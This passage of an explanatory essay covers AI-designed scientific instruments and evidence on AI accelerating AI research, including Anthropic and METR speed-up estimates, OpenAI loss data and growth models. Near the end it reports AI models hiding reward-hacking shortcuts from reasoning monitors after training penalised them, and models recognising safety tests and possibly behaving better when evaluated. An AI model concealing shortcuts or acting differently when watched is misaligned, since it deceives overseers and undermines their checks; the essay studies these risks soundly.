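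Errors can also pass from one AI system to the next. Phases calculated from a wrong model bias the new structure towards that model, and the structure may later be used to train another AI system. Terwilliger's group found substantial errors in about 10 per cent of the parts that AlphaFold had predicted with the highest confidence. The measured X-ray strengths limit this risk, because a badly wrong model fits them poorly.

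### Searching for a better gravitational-wave detector

Computers can also design the instrument itself. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, looked for alternatives to LIGO's layout of lasers and mirrors. Their search worked roughly as follows:

1. They described a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts, general enough to contain an enormous number of possible detectors.
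2. The computer gave each part random properties, such as a mirror's reflectivity or its distance from the next one.
3. A simulator calculated how much noise the resulting detector would have at each frequency.
4. The computer changed all the properties slightly in the direction that reduced the noise, and repeated this until it could find no further improvement. It then began again from another random start.
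5. The physicists removed parts that made no difference and tried to understand why the remaining ones worked.

This is numerical optimisation and needs no language model. The physicists limited quantities such as laser power to keep the designs realistic. They published 50 designs that beat the best existing plan for the same kind of site. They calculated that the best of them could observe up to 50 times the volume of space, which corresponds to a range about 3.7 times as long. Squeezed light, by comparison, extended LIGO's range by less than a fifth. The 50-fold figure applies to the most favourable kind of signal, and most of the gains were smaller.

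Nobody has built a full-size detector to any of these designs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Rana Adhikari's group at first found the computer's layouts almost incomprehensible. One layout sent light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it left the detector. The physicists eventually connected this with an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had published decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that using it from the start would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive.

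Researchers have since made the search faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a neural network that imitates the slow simulator. The computer uses the network to find promising designs, checks them with the simulator and adds the results to the network's training data. Within hours, this method found better designs than the older one had found in five days. In quantum optics, Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that a group led by Sören Arlt in Tübingen has trained a language model to write general recipes for families of experiments.

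Physicists have built some smaller computer-designed experiments. Krenn's software found a simpler way to *entangle* two particles that have never met, or link them so that measurements on one are correlated with measurements on the other. Xiao-Song Ma's group in Nanjing built a working version with photons and published the result in 2024. *esQueranto* (2026), which introduces newer design software, cites that result. An experiment of this kind fits on a table, so a group can test it in months or a few years.

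All these programs search among combinations of effects that physicists have put into a simulator. They can find an arrangement people have overlooked, like the extra ring, but they can't use an effect that nobody has discovered. No such program could have designed the PALM microscope before 1997, because nobody knew that violet light would switch a fluorescent protein back on.

### Slow experiments

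Evans argued in *Nature* in August 2026 that designing tools may be AI's main contribution to science. Krauss's finding that major discoveries depend on new methods and tools makes this plausible. But somebody still has to build and test each new tool, and AI speeds up that work much less than it speeds up design.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had described this difficulty in May in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They were arguing against the idea that AI systems can do natural science on their own, but the argument also applies to tool design. They think progress depends on how quickly and completely a system detects its errors. A computer can check a mathematical proof in seconds. Calculating whether a new material is stable takes hours and gives only an indication. Making the material can take months, and then somebody has to interpret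 the result.

In materials science, AI predictions have far outpaced experimental confirmation. Google DeepMind's system GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, which Kohli describes as equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress. Xinhua's *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026) reports that experiments have confirmed less than 0.2 per cent of the predictions, or at most about 760 crystals if the percentage refers to the stable ones. Most of the others may well be stable too, but they remain unconfirmed because nobody has tried to make them. Kohli agrees that laboratories must test the promising ones and hopes that robotic laboratories will help.

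Gravitational-wave detectors are in some ways an easier case, because physicists know the laws of optics well enough to simulate a design's performance fairly accurately. But simulators leave things out. LIGO's engineers had to replace flawed mirrors and block stray light in a carefully designed detector, and an unfamiliar layout would probably bring new problems of this sort. A full-size detector takes many years to build, so physicists could test only one or two designs in a decade. Prototypes would be quicker but could not reveal every fault.

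Bisht and colleagues also worry that AI narrows the questions scientists ask. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent. In their own experiment, 12 leading language models from four companies proposed similar hypotheses when given the same scientific problem. The models may have agreed because the evidence supports those hypotheses, but such agreement is more worrying when the evidence contradicts the literature. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible, and Bisht and colleagues think a system trained on the literature would probably have dismissed it as an error.

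Their argument is strongest for knowledge that never reaches print, such as failed experiments. Laboratory notebooks already contain some of this knowledge. In 2016 chemists trained a program on records that included years of unpublished failures, and used it to choose conditions for making new crystals. Its choices succeeded in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 78 per cent for those of experienced chemists.

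## Where AI research follows the instrument loop and where it does not

After a computer designs a detector, people still have to build it, but AI systems that work on AI mostly produce more software. The claim here is that AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. It does not specify how large that part is or how much sooner the better systems arrive. It is also a weaker claim than *recursive self-improvement*, which usually means that AI systems improve their successors with little or no human help.

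Researchers measure AI models and use the results to train better ones, much as Fermilab's staff found and fixed the Tevatron's weak points. Unlike accelerators, AI models also contribute to the research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next.

### Code, research and pace at Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, has published figures on how much of its code Claude writes. The share is 80 per cent in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90 per cent in The Decoder. In its October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, the company reported over 90 per cent for September. It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

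The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Kwa, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, started from an earlier Anthropic figure of an eightfold rise in code per person. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa argued that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the output of both. Under the same assumption, an eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of the time. People probably now write more code for each result. One reader of Kwa's post objected that a team can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

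Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the system under study was also part of the measuring apparatus.

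METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

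If that is right, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and what now takes a year would take 20 months. This loop would then pass the test of necessity, because Anthropic could not have built the same models by the same date without AI's help.

The estimate is very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't check the basis for the 80 per cent figure.

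METR's public figures use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit better succeeds 73 per cent of the time. The formula sets the size of a unit, so "twice as fast" means twice as many units a year, which need not mean twice as much useful work.

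*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation for the speed-up. In 2024 OpenAI began to train models to reason at length using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may simply have gained the same benefit later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did originally, and they are not.

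Epoch AI also found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR's team accepts that other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. The disagreement is over why the faster pace has continued, and most of the evidence on that is redacted.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its *loss*, or log-perplexity, is

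L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A model that has seen the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum, while one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.30.

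In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki released the company's results for models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 17 per cent a year after it.

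The record shows that pretraining improved faster, but not that AI was the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Ordinary human research, released all at once and followed by larger training runs, could have caused the speedup. This explanation fits the data well, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

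Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, so if a new model divides the same file into 10 per cent fewer tokens, its loss rises by 11 per cent even if it predicts the file equally well. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the published figures do not correct for this, the early years look too flat and the ratio of 7.1 is too high. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because the sample of code was small.

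Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Conversely, loss shows a break that does not appear in the capability indexes. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

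### A microscope for neural networks

AI research most resembles the older sciences in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compared their tools to early microscopes and hoped that studying small parts closely would do for neural networks what the discovery of cells did for biology.

A neuron in such a network is a number that the network calculates from its input. Researchers collect the images or texts that make the number largest and look for what they have in common. In a network that recognises images, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars by combining earlier detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Other neurons were harder to understand, such as one that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

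AI models now help with this work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to study the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model:

1. GPT-4 received passages of text marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what made the neuron active.
2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other passages.
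3. A program compared the predictions with the real activity.

Only about 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. The third step matters because it tests an AI-written explanation against a measurement instead of another model's assessment.

Because neurons can respond to unrelated things, most researchers concluded that networks spread each concept over many neurons, and they built extra networks to separate the concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these extra networks were mostly unnecessary. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In November Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*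 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If they are right, some of the neurons' apparent confusion came from how researchers read them, much as vacuum workers blamed their pumps when the gauge was at fault. Researchers can test such a claim far more quickly in AI, because they can change a neuron's value and see whether the model's output changes as their explanation predicts.

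A few findings of this kind have helped people design new networks. *Induction heads*, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, are parts of a network that continue repeated patterns. If "Joseph Fraunhofer" appeared earlier in a text, they predict "Fraunhofer" after the next "Joseph". Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested for this ability while designing a new network, because earlier networks of the same type did badly at it. Developers still make most improvements by trying a change and measuring the result.

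### When a benchmark stops responding

Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 5 per cent of its questions, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the model's true error rate falls tenfold, from 2 to 0.2 per cent, its score rises only from 93.1 to 94.8 per cent. The false floor in vacuum gauges hid progress in the same way.

The remedy is also similar, because evaluators have to build a test that can measure beyond the old limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR has added tasks that would take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

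Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in a well-known programming benchmark.

### What speeds up the AI loop and what slows it down

An instrument supplies observations and people do the rest, whereas AI models can also propose experiments, write code and judge results. This should make the AI loop faster, because people often took years to turn a finding into an instrument design, as they did with the finding about soft X-rays in vacuum gauges.

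So far, AI models are better at coding than at judgement. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

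The AI loop is much faster than the older ones because programs can be copied. Superconductivity took 72 years to reach a large accelerator, while an AI company can give a better program to all its researchers and AI agents the same day. But the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, so it may be months before a finding about pretraining can be used in the next model.

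Physicists knew the diffraction limit and the standard quantum limit from theory, so they could calculate how much room for improvement remained. Pretraining loss must also have a floor, because nobody can predict every word of a text, but its exact level is unknown. Reaching that floor would not end progress, since reinforcement learning can improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. The AI loop may therefore have more room to improve than a microscope limited by diffraction, or it may slow down with little warning.

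Both kinds of loop need outside inputs, which in AI are mainly chips, electricity and data. A better AI model brings in money that can buy more chips, whereas astronomers could not pay for better image sensors by selling their images. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so limited supplies of chips and electricity probably slow the AI loop.

Data may run short too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with typical public methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 44-fold, which means efficiency nearly doubled every year. If most of the gain comes from data, progress could stall once developers have gained all they can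 from existing text, unless AI-written text can replace it, which Patel and Han did not test.

### Checking the results

A wrong measurement usually conflicts with other evidence eventually, as it did when Regnault compared mercury thermometers. AI research has similar checks for some of its results. A program either passes its tests or fails, and if two models divide unseen text into the same tokens, the one with the lower loss has predicted it better.

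Other results need judgement, such as whether an experiment was worth doing or whether a model is safe. If one AI model grades another, the two may share the same errors, because developers often train them on similar data and in similar ways. Their agreement is then weak evidence, like the agreement between vacuum gauges of the same design. Surveying people does not solve the problem. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the survey was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

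Training against a check can also make the check less reliable. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is taking improper shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, because shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent. But the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

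A faulty vacuum gauge can mislead its users, but it pursues no goal. Training pushes an AI model towards whatever earns a reward, which may include looking good to the people or programs that check it. METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their safety from tests of their ability, often because something about the situation looks fake. A vacuum gauge works the same way in a calibration as in an experiment, but a model that can recognise a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use.

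Dealing with these problems slows the loop, because developers have to keep some checks out of training and have people review more of the work. Developers who ignore the problems can move faster, but some of their apparent progress may be false.

Some developers are also considering slowing down on purpose, which instrument makers had no comparable reason to do. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits to loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning,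 which loss does not measure.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company says in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had passed a separate early warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

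### Returns to AI research

In the growth model used for instruments, each doubling of performance comes sooner than the last only if the feedback exponent φ is above 1. Economists who study software usually estimate a related number, r. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If A is efficiency and R is total effort, then

A = Rʳ,

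leaving out a constant. Suppose that AI systems did all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that was twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per year would rise in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

φ = 2 − 1/r.

Progress would therefore keep speeding up if r were above 1, and each doubling would take longer than the last if r were below 1.

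Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. These estimates all predate the speed-ups of 2026.

The recent data do not settle the question either. A loop with φ above 1 should keep accelerating. According to nostalgebraist, each company's progress instead changed once, from a roughly straight line to a steeper one. Such a single step looks more like a new technology on the Livingston curve than growing feedback. However, the steeper line at Anthropic covers only about a year, which is too short to rule out an accelerating curve.

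### Whether experiments will limit the loop

The calculation above assumes that AI research needs only researchers, but it also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiments).

If the number of experiments stays the same, a hundred times as much labour gives only ten times the output.

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. A model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If computing power grows at a rate k and efficiency at a rate m, then doubling total growth without raising k requires efficiency to grow at k + 2m, which is 2 + k/m times its old rate. This multiple is 3 if the two rates were equal and 2.5 if k was half of m. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Labour must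 then have risen by the square of that multiple, or 4 to 9 times.

Cotra rounds this up to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner and leaves harder ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of 12-fold, but METR's doubts about surveys apply here too. Even if the figure is right, a tenfold speed-up for researchers only doubled the pace of progress, which shows how much research limits the effect of faster labour.

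The table shows how a shortage of experiments would change the growth model. If the number of useful experiments is fixed, φ falls to 1.5 − 1/r, so r must be above 2 for progress to keep speeding up.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last, if experiments are plentiful | The same, if experiments are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times | 1.3 times |
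| 2 | 0.7 times | the same |
| 3.6 | 0.6 times | 0.9 times |

Better algorithms might avoid the shortage. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, and progress then follows the middle column. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027. Patel and Han add that AI researchers could easily automate much of the work on data, since they can train models on different selections of text and compare the results. Cotra calculates that if the present speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

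The argument for a lasting shortage is that small experiments may not be enough. Careful data filtering helps small models a lot, but Patel and Han suspect that it helps large ones less and may even harm them. Researchers who tested filtering only on small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones. If ideas have to be tested on models close to the largest in use, each experiment gets bigger as the models do, and efficiency gains do not let researchers run more experiments.

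*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra labour could replace computing power in AI research. It largely could when the paper counted all the computing power available for research, but not when the paper counted how many experiments the companies could run at close to the size of the largest models.

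METR's newer assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against an early shortage, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.
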